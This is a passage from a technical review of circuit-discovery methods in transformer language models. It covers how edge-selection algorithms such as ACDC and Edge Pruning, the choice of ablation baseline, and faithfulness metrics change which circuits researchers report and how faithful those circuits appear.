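In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to how edges are selected. The first was the filter mentioned earlier, which drops edges with unstable signs. For IOI in GPT-2 small, such edges made up 9.1% of those with non-negligible scores. The second reserved a share of the circuit for the top positive edges and filled the rest by absolute score. The third replaced greedy search with integer programming, which looks for the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to a size limit and a ban on dead ends. With a limit of two edges in the example above, it would return the path through A.

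For each of the two MIB measures, the team chose its best combination of changes on validation data. On test data, each combination beat greedy search in four of six pairings of model and task, but the gains were small. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance from the full model's behaviour fell from 0.031 to 0.029. The sign filter alone had unpredictable effects. In validation tests on IOI, it reduced this distance from 0.056 to 0.035 in Gemma-2 2B but raised it from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

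Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy search did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are still inaccurate. Redundancy may also explain the small gain, since a sum of separate scores can't show that one of two interchangeable edges is enough.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC takes redundancy into account by testing each edge after it has removed others. If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, it deletes edge $e$ when

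$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau,$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence and $\tau$ is the threshold.

The result depends on the order of testing. In the three-node network from the introduction, a search for the verb circuit would delete whichever of P and Q it tested first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. This numbering is arbitrary, but it could determine which of two interchangeable heads a researcher reports. Conmy and colleagues found one task on which the order affected their results.

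The threshold limits how much each deletion can increase the divergence, but not the total increase. If $\tau$ is 0.001 and ACDC deletes 30,000 edges, the final divergence could in principle approach 30. For comparison, a circuit that gave each of the two names in an IOI prompt a probability of one half would have a divergence of about 0.69 from a model that gave the correct name a probability of 1. A small threshold doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, so researchers still have to test the final circuit.

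ACDC also tends to miss components with negative effects. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric, ACDC never recovered the IOI heads that lower the correct name's logit, because deleting such a head improves the metric. KL divergence measures any change in the predictions, but ACDC still found these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are very sensitive to settings and to the choice of metric.

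### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a selection instead of ranking edges or testing them in turn. They leave the model's weights alone and give each edge a mask $z$ between 0 and 1. The receiving node gets

$$z\,y + (1 - z)\,\tilde{y},$$

where $y$ is the sending node's current output and $\tilde{y}$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The researchers raise the target during training and sometimes set it above 100%. The model can't reach such a target, but it keeps up the pressure to remove edges.

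Most masks end up near 0 or 1, but some don't, so one more cutoff is necessary. Bhaskar and colleagues use the average mask value as the share of edges to keep. They search for the rounding threshold that keeps exactly this share, and that threshold usually lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants a circuit of a different size can change the threshold.

Training the masks together works well. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, the three methods below each used 200 examples and removed about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges.

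| Method | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 |
| ACDC | 0.92 |
| EAP | 3.47 |

These circuits are the same size, but only one is better than random guessing between the two names. Edge Pruning could also match ACDC's faithfulness with 2.65 times fewer edges.

A circuit may leave out backup components. Bhaskar and colleagues deleted single edges from a circuit and from the full model. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges mattered only in the circuit. One explanation they offer is that the full model has backups for these edges that the circuit lacks.

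### Size as an input

A rule that keeps the top *k* edges fixes the circuit's size in advance, so a compact result can hide how much lies outside it. Suppose the scores of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges fall as 1/rank, so that the second edge scores half as much as the first and the third scores a third as much. The top 1% is 325 edges, and its share of the total score is

$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{325} 1/r}{\sum_{r=1}^{32{,}491} 1/r} \approx \frac{6.36}{10.97} \approx 58\%.$$

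A researcher can draw a neat circuit of 325 edges even though 42% of the total score lies outside it. The cutoff doesn't fall at a natural boundary either, since the 326th edge scores only 0.3% less than the 325th.

Other score distributions would give a circuit of exactly the same size:

| How scores fall with rank | Edges in the top 1% | Share of total score | Edges needed for 90% of total score |
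|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 325 | 1% | 29,242 |
| 1/√rank | 325 | 10% | about 26,300 |
| 1/rank | 325 | 58% | about 10,850 |
| 1/rank² | 325 | 99.8% | 6 |

The number of edges needed to reach 90% of the total score depends on the scores, and ranges from 6 to over 29,000. A share of the total score isn't the same as a share of the behaviour, because scores predict the combined effect of redundant edges poorly. The 325-edge circuit might therefore be much more or much less faithful than 58% suggests, and the percentage of edges it contains doesn't show which.

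Consistent circuit sizes can also mislead. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points per task and found that the share of removed edges varied by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This mostly shows that the penalty works, since every run used the same target. The choice of edges was less consistent, with Jaccard overlaps between about 0.4 and 0.7.

### When smallness is a finding

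A researcher can instead fix the performance and let the size vary. To compare circuits across tasks, Hanna and colleagues took, for each task, the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85% faithful. The circuit for hypernymy, the category-naming task, was much larger than the others. Its size is a finding about GPT-2 small, at least relative to their scoring methods, because the same rule could have returned a small circuit.

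Such a size is still only an upper limit. The search usually checks a few sizes along one ranking, and a different method may find something smaller, as Edge Pruning did on IOI. The result also needs a control, because a flexible search may find a small circuit even where no mechanism exists. Conmy and colleagues ran their methods on reset networks, which lack the trained model's ability to do the task. All the methods matched the trained networks' predictions more closely than the reset networks'. But two older pruning methods made some progress on reset networks, which Conmy and colleagues take as evidence that those methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

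With such checks, a circuit can support the claim that a small number of edges is enough for a task, even if the researcher influenced the circuit's size. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found a circuit with 1,041 of 3.87 million edges, or 0.03%, for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". It was right 79% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model, although the two gave different answers on 10% of examples.

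### Varying the performance target

The performance target is also a choice. Sheng and Fu (2026) examine how much such choices matter in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers of about 416 million parameters on synthetic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Given a goal, such as proving "p and q" from separate proofs of p and q, the model must predict the next proof step. Each task requires one logical rule or several. Sheng and Fu generated the tasks themselves, so they could change names and formatting while keeping the logic fixed.

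They extracted three kinds of graph from each model:

- The *core circuit* contains MLP neurons and individual channels of attention output. A learned mask selects them, and the researchers save the mask with the best accuracy, using size only to help break ties.
- The *extended support graph* uses the same approach but includes more types of component, such as those that read from the residual stream or determine where a head attends.
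- The *fixed-loss pruning graph* is the smallest tested set of top-ranked components that keeps the model's loss within a given budget.

In the main comparison, the core circuits contained between 51% and 78% of the available nodes on average. When a method prioritizes accuracy and doesn't force the circuit to be small, a circuit described as compact can include most of the model.

For the pruning graph, Sheng and Fu varied the loss budget while keeping each ranking fixed. They compared three groups of models, initially trained on single-rule proofs, multi-rule proofs or both. All the models then had the same reinforcement learning on multi-rule proofs.

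| Loss budget | Runs that met the budget | Average share of nodes kept | Groups from largest graph to smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 30% | 36% | Both, single-rule, multi-rule |
| 0.08 | 63% | 28% | Single-rule, both, multi-rule |
| 0.12 | 71% | 25% | Single-rule, both, multi-rule |
| 0.16 | 74% | 24% | Single-rule, both, multi-rule |
| 0.20 | 76% | 24% | Single-rule, both, multi-rule |

A researcher who used only the strictest budget would report that training on both kinds of proof led to the largest graphs, but at every other budget single-rule training did. This reversal may partly reflect how often no tested size met the strictest budget. That happened 70% of the time, and in those cases Sheng and Fu used the size with the lowest loss.

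The multi-rule group had the smallest pruning graphs at every budget. At each budget, the order of the three groups was also the same whether Sheng and Fu represented a head's query and key as one node or two. Repeating the extraction of the core circuit gave the same order each time, but there the models trained on both kinds of proof had the smallest circuits. Sheng and Fu compare sizes only within one kind of graph, because the three kinds have different nodes. A claim that one form of training produces smaller circuits therefore has to specify the kind of graph, and for pruning graphs it may also depend on the budget.

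### Ties at the cutoff

A top-*k* rule also needs a way to break ties. Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. In each model, they counted the selected connections that ran through each of the 1,024 attention heads and took the ten heads with the highest counts. On problems that both models solved, the two lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67, which suggests that the models rely on many of the same heads.

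However, many heads had equal counts, and the code broke ties by index number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, although the graphs and scores were the same. For example, if 200 heads tied for all ten places in both models, taking the lowest index numbers would select the same ten heads twice, for an overlap of 1. Two random draws of ten would have an average of 0.5 heads in common, for an overlap of about 0.03.

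A significance test did not expose the problem. Random sets of heads drawn from those in the top-ten lists had an average overlap of 0.20, so the original 0.67 looked highly significant (p < 0.001). The test rules out random selection, but two lists can also agree because the same arbitrary rule produced both. Sheng and Fu then ranked the heads in another pair of models by how much ablating each one raised the loss. The top-ten lists overlapped by 0.006, about what chance would give.

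### Keeping only edges that survive every setting

If no single cutoff is clearly right, researchers can try several and keep only what passes all of them. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for attribution graphs, which trace influence through a version of the model in which more interpretable components replace the MLP blocks. Parekh scores the graph once and prunes it under several settings. Each setting combines a node threshold and an edge threshold, for example keeping the nodes that account for 60% of the influence on the output and the edges that account for 95%. An edge's stability is the share of settings that keep it, and the consensus circuit contains only edges with a stability of 1.

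For one prompt, three settings gave these results:

| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 60% and 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| Thresholds of 80% and 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Thresholds of 90% and 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Consensus of all three | 625 | 0.78 |
| The 625 most influential edges from any setting | 625 | 0.73 |

Parekh's consensus is the intersection of three graphs built with different thresholds. Each stricter graph lies inside the looser ones, so the intersection is just the strictest graph, and a researcher could have got the same circuit by using the strictest setting alone. Parekh emphasises that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union of the three graphs and retains more influence than an equally large set of the most influential edges, but the strictest graph has the same size and influence.

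The consensus contains only the edges that survive every setting, so testing more settings can only shrink it. With a grid of 25 settings, it had 180 edges and retained 0.72 of the influence. Keeping edges that survived at least half of the settings gave 1,588 edges and retained 0.82. A researcher using this method therefore chooses which settings to include and how many of them an edge must survive, instead of choosing a cutoff.

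Parekh also tested whether the consensus picks out parts of the model that matter. He set half of the model's activations to zero, then restored those at the layers and token positions of the consensus nodes. Restoring these positions helped more than restoring a matched set of other positions on 17 of 20 prompts. When he replaced activations with ones from a different prompt instead of zeros, restoring the consensus positions helped more on only 13 of 20, which could easily be chance. Both tests concern positions, so they can't show that the excluded edges are unimportant.

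The consensus circuit misses many influential edges. In the three-setting example, Parekh counts 6,214 that appeared in only one or two of the graphs. Together they carried 45% of the influence of all the edges found, almost as much as the 47% carried by the consensus. He suggests reporting them separately as possible alternative routes to the same prediction. If someone removes the consensus circuit to disable a behaviour, these edges may keep the behaviour working.

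## What the removed components are replaced with

A transformer can't run with missing activations, so researchers who test a circuit have to replace every activation outside it with another value. This value, called the ablation baseline, determines what information is still available outside the circuit. The same circuit can therefore look faithful with one baseline and useless with another.

### Five baselines

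Suppose one node in a language model outputs 6 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 if it is singular. The model favours "are" when the output is above 5 and "is" when it is below 5, more strongly the further the output is from 5. At 6 or 4, it gives the correct verb a probability of 99%. The output is the sum of 5, which is the same for every prompt, and +1 or −1, which depends on whether the subject is plural or singular.

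*Zero ablation* replaces the output with 0, which deletes both parts. Since 0 is far below 5, the model predicts "is" with near certainty on every prompt. Li and Subramani, who used zero ablation in their main tests, call zero arbitrary because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

*Noise ablation* adds random numbers, usually to the embeddings of some of the tokens, which blurs the information without fully deleting it. If the noise on the node's output has a standard deviation of 3, the output is still above 5 on 63% of plural prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measured this leftover information in GPT-2 XL with prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise on the subject's embeddings lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing those embeddings with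 a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%.

*Mean ablation* replaces the node's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. With equal numbers of plural and singular subjects, the average is 5, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes the difference between plural and singular. The average can still leak information. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position, but IOI prompts vary in length, so the mean at the last position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

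*Resample ablation* replaces the node's output with its output on another prompt, either a random one from the same task or the paired corrupted prompt. Researchers often call the second version counterfactual ablation. Resampling preserves whatever the two prompts share, but it also inserts new information. For example, replacing the node's output with 4 on a plural prompt makes the model confidently choose the wrong verb.

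Li and Janson proposed *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions. In this example that constant is 5, the same as the mean. If nine in ten subjects were plural, the mean would be 5.8 but the best constant would be about 5.46.

The table shows the KL divergence from the original predictions when half of the subjects are plural.

| Baseline | What replaces an output of 6 | Average KL divergence |
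|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.43 |
| Noise | 6 plus noise | 3.54 |
| Resample from the corrupted prompt | 4 | 4.50 |
| Resample from a random prompt | 6 or 4 | 2.25 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0.64 |

The node does the same job in every row, but its apparent importance varies by a factor of 18.

### How far an ablation takes the model from normal

Many researchers prefer resampling because each replacement value is one that the node produces, but the combination of old and new values may still be abnormal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both normal. Patching the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance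 of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin.

The effect depends on how similar the two prompts are. All Greater-Than prompts in Li and Janson's dataset share one template, so a random second prompt has the same kind of word at each position. IOI prompts come from many templates, so resampling may put the activation for "and" where the model had one for "store". Li and Janson's best circuits for Greater-Than had a KL divergence of 0.056 with random resampling and 0.021 with paired prompts. For IOI, the figures were 1.779 and 0.191.

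Abnormal activations don't always distort a result. Grant and colleagues call an abnormal activation harmless if later layers still produce the same output. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which can make an experiment appear to confirm a false hypothesis. Li and Janson argue that nearly every ablation creates an abnormal combination of activations, because one can usually work out a neuron's value from the others in its layer. In their view, the abnormality matters only if later computation responds to it.

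### The other choices in an ablation

The baseline is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues use to describe an ablation.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, separate query, key and value inputs, or neurons |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resample |
| Token positions | All positions or selected ones |
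| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A node-level test is easier for a circuit made of edges to pass than an edge-level test, because every node in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the difference in five Pythia models on a copying task, where "A B C D … A B C" should continue with "D". Keeping only the edges that ACDC had selected under every input condition gave an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62. Also keeping every other edge leaving the same nodes gave 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model the difference was 0.85.

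Token positions matter because a head may contribute to a task at only one of them, such as the final word. The text usually starts with a marker token that is the same for every prompt, and heads often attend to it when no other token is relevant. Li and Janson leave its activations unchanged even in zero ablation, because they carry no information about the prompt and work more like part of the architecture.

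Researchers can test a circuit in four ways, by corrupting or restoring either the circuit or everything else. In a clean run, corrupting the circuit should destroy performance and corrupting everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit should bring back the right answer and restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit's nodes is a weaker test of sufficiency than corrupting every edge outside it, because restored nodes also send clean signals along edges that don't belong to the circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* notes that most circuit searches corrupt clean runs.

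### The IOI circuit under different ablations

Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit using one combination of these choices. They ablated nodes at selected token positions, replacing each activation with its mean over prompts that contained three different names. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways, scoring it by its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

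| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though the difference was significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at all token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the full model does. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favours the wrong name. Scores also depended on the order of averaging and varied widely between prompts. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at selected positions, the median score was well above 100%. This test best matches the claim of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. If they had used it, they might have trusted the circuit less or chosen different edges.

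Other circuits were just as sensitive. One completes variable names in the documentation of Python functions, in a small model without MLP blocks. The researchers who found it tested it by resampling nodes. In edge-level tests, it did much better with mean ablation than with resampling.

Another circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, is for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model gave 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so its activations supply a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, though its discoverers had only wanted to find where the model looks up the fact, not everything needed to state it.

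Zero ablation can give the wrong components higher scores. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to low-resource languages, compares a circuit of attention heads with a control set called "near-zero". On several languages, keeping only the control heads in the 3-billion-parameter model gave higher faithfulness than keeping only the circuit. But removing the control heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. According to the paper, faithfulness under zero ablation may reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that had been interfering with the task.

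### An edge that carries only a position

Because conflicting scores don't show which one is right, Miller and colleagues turned to Tracr models. These are tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program, so researchers know the algorithm in advance. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

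Besides the input and output, only an MLP block and a later attention head contribute to this model's computation. The head receives the MLP block's output and also has a direct edge from the input. It uses that direct edge only for each character's position in the sequence.

If we replace the value on this edge with its value from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x, the characters change but the positions stay the same. The head uses only the positions, so the patch has no effect and the edge drops out of the circuit. If we replace the value with zeros instead, the head loses the positions and the output is wrong, so the edge stays in the circuit.

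Conmy and colleagues had tested three search algorithms on this model: ACDC, a second that learns a mask, and a third that ranks components by gradients. They used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but all three algorithms worked by resampling or by approximating it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted the last two to work on edges and took the edges needed under resampling as the correct answer. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly, both on this model and on a second compiled model that reverses a sequence. These models are far simpler than GPT-2, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the algorithms work on real models. But it shows that a search can appear to fail only because the reference circuit was defined with a different type of ablation.

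A similar mismatch may affect comparisons between baselines in real models. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with three baselines, then tested all the circuits with paired corrupted prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuit's distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.03 when the search used the same paired prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with fitted constants. They had expected paired prompts to do best because the search then resembles the test. But in their small model with a known circuit, paired prompts were slightly worse at ranking the true edges above the others, scoring 73% compared with 78% for means and 77% for fitted constants.

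### Fitting the replacement value

Li and Janson wanted a baseline that measures how much a component matters for a task. They define this as the gap between the full model and the best performance the model could have achieved without the component. For a node $n$, optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M(x \mid n \leftarrow a)\big),$$

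where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction for prompt $x$ and the average is over prompts from the task. There is no formula for $a^*$, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

Their argument rests on two ways an ablation can do harm. *Deletion* removes information the model needs. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, which makes the model respond as if it had received a different prompt or puts it in a state that never arose in training. Only the harm from deletion reflects the value of what the component contributed. In the verb example, the value 5 only deletes the subject's number, and the divergence is 0.64. On a plural prompt, the value 4 also indicates that the subject is singular, and the divergence is 4.50.

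No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses of particular constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Zero ablation, mean ablation and random resampling all use replacements that are independent of the prompt, so they delete as much as optimal ablation does. Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

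In GPT-2 small, this extra loss was large. Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP block separately on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under random resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation, but 89% of that with paired prompts. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of paired prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation doesn't need pairs, which are hard to construct for many behaviours. For instance, "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" no longer line up word for word after the "not".

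To find whole circuits with optimal ablation, Li and Janson learned which edges to keep while fitting one constant per node. On IOI, a 1,000-edge circuit found this way had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best circuit with paired prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with random resampling. The differences were larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest losses on Greater-Than. A claim that a few hundred edges account for a behaviour is therefore easiest to support with optimal ablation.

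Li and Janson also compared these circuits with ones that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. With the other baselines, circuits smaller than the hand-found ones had losses 70–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since careful manual work had presumably found the important components. But Hanna and colleagues showed that the hand-found IOI circuit misses necessary connections through the MLP blocks. Another possible explanation for the smaller gap under optimal ablation is that the fitted constants partly make up for what is missing.

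### Whether the constant does some of the work

The three-node network from the introduction shows how this could happen. Its pronoun score is min(P, R), where P and R are both 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. Setting R to 0 breaks the pronoun on every plural prompt, so R looks essential. But the best constant for R is 1, and min(P, 1) is P, so the network makes no mistakes and optimal ablation gives R an importance of 0. It gives P an importance of 0 for the same reason.

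By Li and Janson's definition, this is correct, because either node alone carries enough information to choose the pronoun. But the original network needed both nodes to be active, and the constant removed that requirement. {P} and {R} are now each a perfect circuit for the pronoun. Anyone who relied on this result and set R to 0 would break the behaviour.

Li and Janson fitted constants to random circuits to check whether the constants alone can produce a behaviour. The circuits had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. The table gives the KL divergence from the full model.

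| Circuit | Mean | Random resample | Paired prompts | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, random edges | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI, learned edges | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than, random edges | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-Than, learned edges | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The constants improved random circuits somewhat but did not come close to making them work. To save time, Li and Janson fitted the constants for only 200 training steps here, compared with 10,000 in a full run, which may be why paired prompts did better on Greater-Than. In a smaller check, training the constants for longer barely improved the random circuits.

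This rules out the strong version of the objection, that the constants can turn arbitrary edges into an IOI circuit. But the constants might still fill a small gap in an almost complete circuit, since one vector per node gives GPT-2 small roughly 19,000 fitted numbers. Random circuits can't test for this because they are missing too much.

Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may bring out mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But the backup heads in IOI, and Chen and colleagues' two nearly separate IOI subgraphs, suggest that GPT-2 small has plenty of spare mechanisms. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers dispute how often patching activates dormant pathways.

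### Error in the measurement or part of the question

Li and Janson treat the differences between baselines mainly as measurement error. Miller and colleagues think the baseline helps define the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation to find a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation to find one that only chooses between names. Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about corrupted prompts. If the corruption replaces a name with a random one, the circuit's task is to prefer the right name to a random name, which is narrower than producing the right name.

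Which view applies depends on the baselines being compared. Zero ablation deletes what all the prompts have in common but mean ablation doesn't, so a circuit can pass one test and fail the other without either result being wrong, as in X-Proportion. Mean ablation, random resampling and optimal ablation all delete what distinguishes one prompt from another and can leave the common part in place. When these three disagree about a component, they are still testing the same thing, and the disagreement comes from how the replacement value disturbs later layers.

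Patching can make a model look more modular than it is because it misses whatever the clean and corrupted prompts share, as with the two cabinet sentences in the introduction. If two tasks depend on the same components for tracking word positions and parsing grammar, both circuits may omit those components, and the circuits may not overlap. Under zero ablation, both circuits would include them. Low overlap between circuits found with paired prompts therefore shows only that the model processes the contrast within each pair differently for the two tasks.

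The baseline can also affect whether a study finds specialisation within one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracts separate copying circuits for rare and common tokens and tests whether the edges found for only one group help that group most. With resampling, these edges raised accuracy on their own group by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than on the others, a significant difference in all five models. With zero ablation the advantage was at most 1.2 points, and with mean ablation it was not significant in any model. The paper concludes that resampling produced the advantage.

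The results don't support so strong a conclusion. Zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, so there was little room for an advantage to appear. In the three largest models, the advantage under mean ablation was 5 to 7 points, larger than under resampling but too variable to reach significance.

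## How faithfulness is defined and tested

After choosing an ablation baseline, researchers still need to measure the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely its behaviour matches the full model's. They use at least four measures, and a circuit can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures

Let $b$ be the full model's average on a task metric such as the logit difference, $m$ the average when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and $b'$ the average when they ablate the whole model.

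*Logit difference recovered* is the circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's:

$$100 \times \frac{m}{b}.$$

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI is a figure of this kind.

The *normalised score* allows for whatever performance is left when the circuit is empty:

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

It is 1 if the circuit matches the full model on average and 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one.

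*KL divergence* compares the full probability distributions. If the model gives token $t$ a probability of $p(t)$ and the circuit gives it $q(t)$, the divergence on one prompt is

$$\sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

and 0 is a perfect match.

*Answer agreement* is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model prefer the same answer, right or wrong.

Suppose a model chooses between two names on four prompts. The table gives invented logit differences, where a negative number means the wrong name has the higher logit.

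| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Circuit Y | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.25 |

If the two names are the only possible answers, the measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Circuit X | Circuit Y |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference recovered | 100% | 50% |
| Normalised score, if $b'$ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
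| Normalised score, if $b'$ = −2.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Answer agreement | 75% | 100% |

Circuit X has a perfect average only because its errors cancel. It is weaker than the model on two prompts, and it gets the fourth prompt right, which the model gets wrong. Circuit Y recovers only half of the logit difference, but it makes the same choice as the model on every prompt, including the fourth.

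The normalised score also depends on the corrupted prompts. If the corruption makes both answers equally likely, $b'$ is 0 and the score is $m/b$. But in subject-verb agreement, the corrupted prompt calls for the opposite answer, so $b'$ is negative. If $b'$ equals $-b$, a circuit that makes "is" and "are" equally likely scores 0.5, and a circuit that keeps only 70% of the metric meets Hanna and colleagues' target of 85%.

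### Agreement on the model's mistakes

Some real circuits resemble Circuit X. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2026) reports answer agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. These are its results for four IOI circuits under mean ablation.

| Circuit | Normalised score | Agreement when GPT-2 small is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
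| Hand-found, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG with KL divergence, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

GPT-2 small gets fewer than 1% of these prompts wrong, so the hand-found circuit's overall agreement with the model is still almost 99%. The objective of the three automated searches was to minimise KL divergence from the model, but the circuits they found failed to reproduce most of its mistakes.

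Part of the gap is because models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small change can flip the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers with similar margins, several gaps on multiple-choice science questions shrank. In one setting with Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on close correct answers was 47%, below the 55% on mistakes. But the gaps on IOI remained.

They also looked for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and token position raised agreement on mistakes from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same structure, agreement on mistakes was 17–41%. Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced this with information from a prompt about a "snack", the extended circuit switched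 back to the right name on 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. GPT-2 small's choice of name therefore depends partly on the object, which a circuit about names leaves out.

Agreement figures need a comparison with chance. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits for image classes in vision transformers agreed with their models on about 90% of images, but random circuits of the same size agreed on up to 68%.

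### Averages and single prompts

Researchers can compute even the simplest measure of faithfulness in two ways. They can average the logit differences across prompts and then compute the percentage, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. The two methods can give very different results.

| | Full model | Circuit | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
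| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Averages first | 3.25 | 3 | 92% |
| Percentages first | | | 187.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues computed the IOI circuit's score this way and also by averaging the percentages for individual prompts, which gave substantially higher figures. A prompt on which the model barely prefers either name can dominate the second calculation. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the prompt scores 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found several outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

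Averaging first avoids this problem but hides variation between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts, and even the middle half of the scores covered a wide range. Scores were consistently higher for prompts that begin "When John and Mary" and continue with "John" than for those that begin "When Mary and John". A search that rewards a good average can select a circuit whose overshoots and undershoots cancel out, as in Circuit X. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

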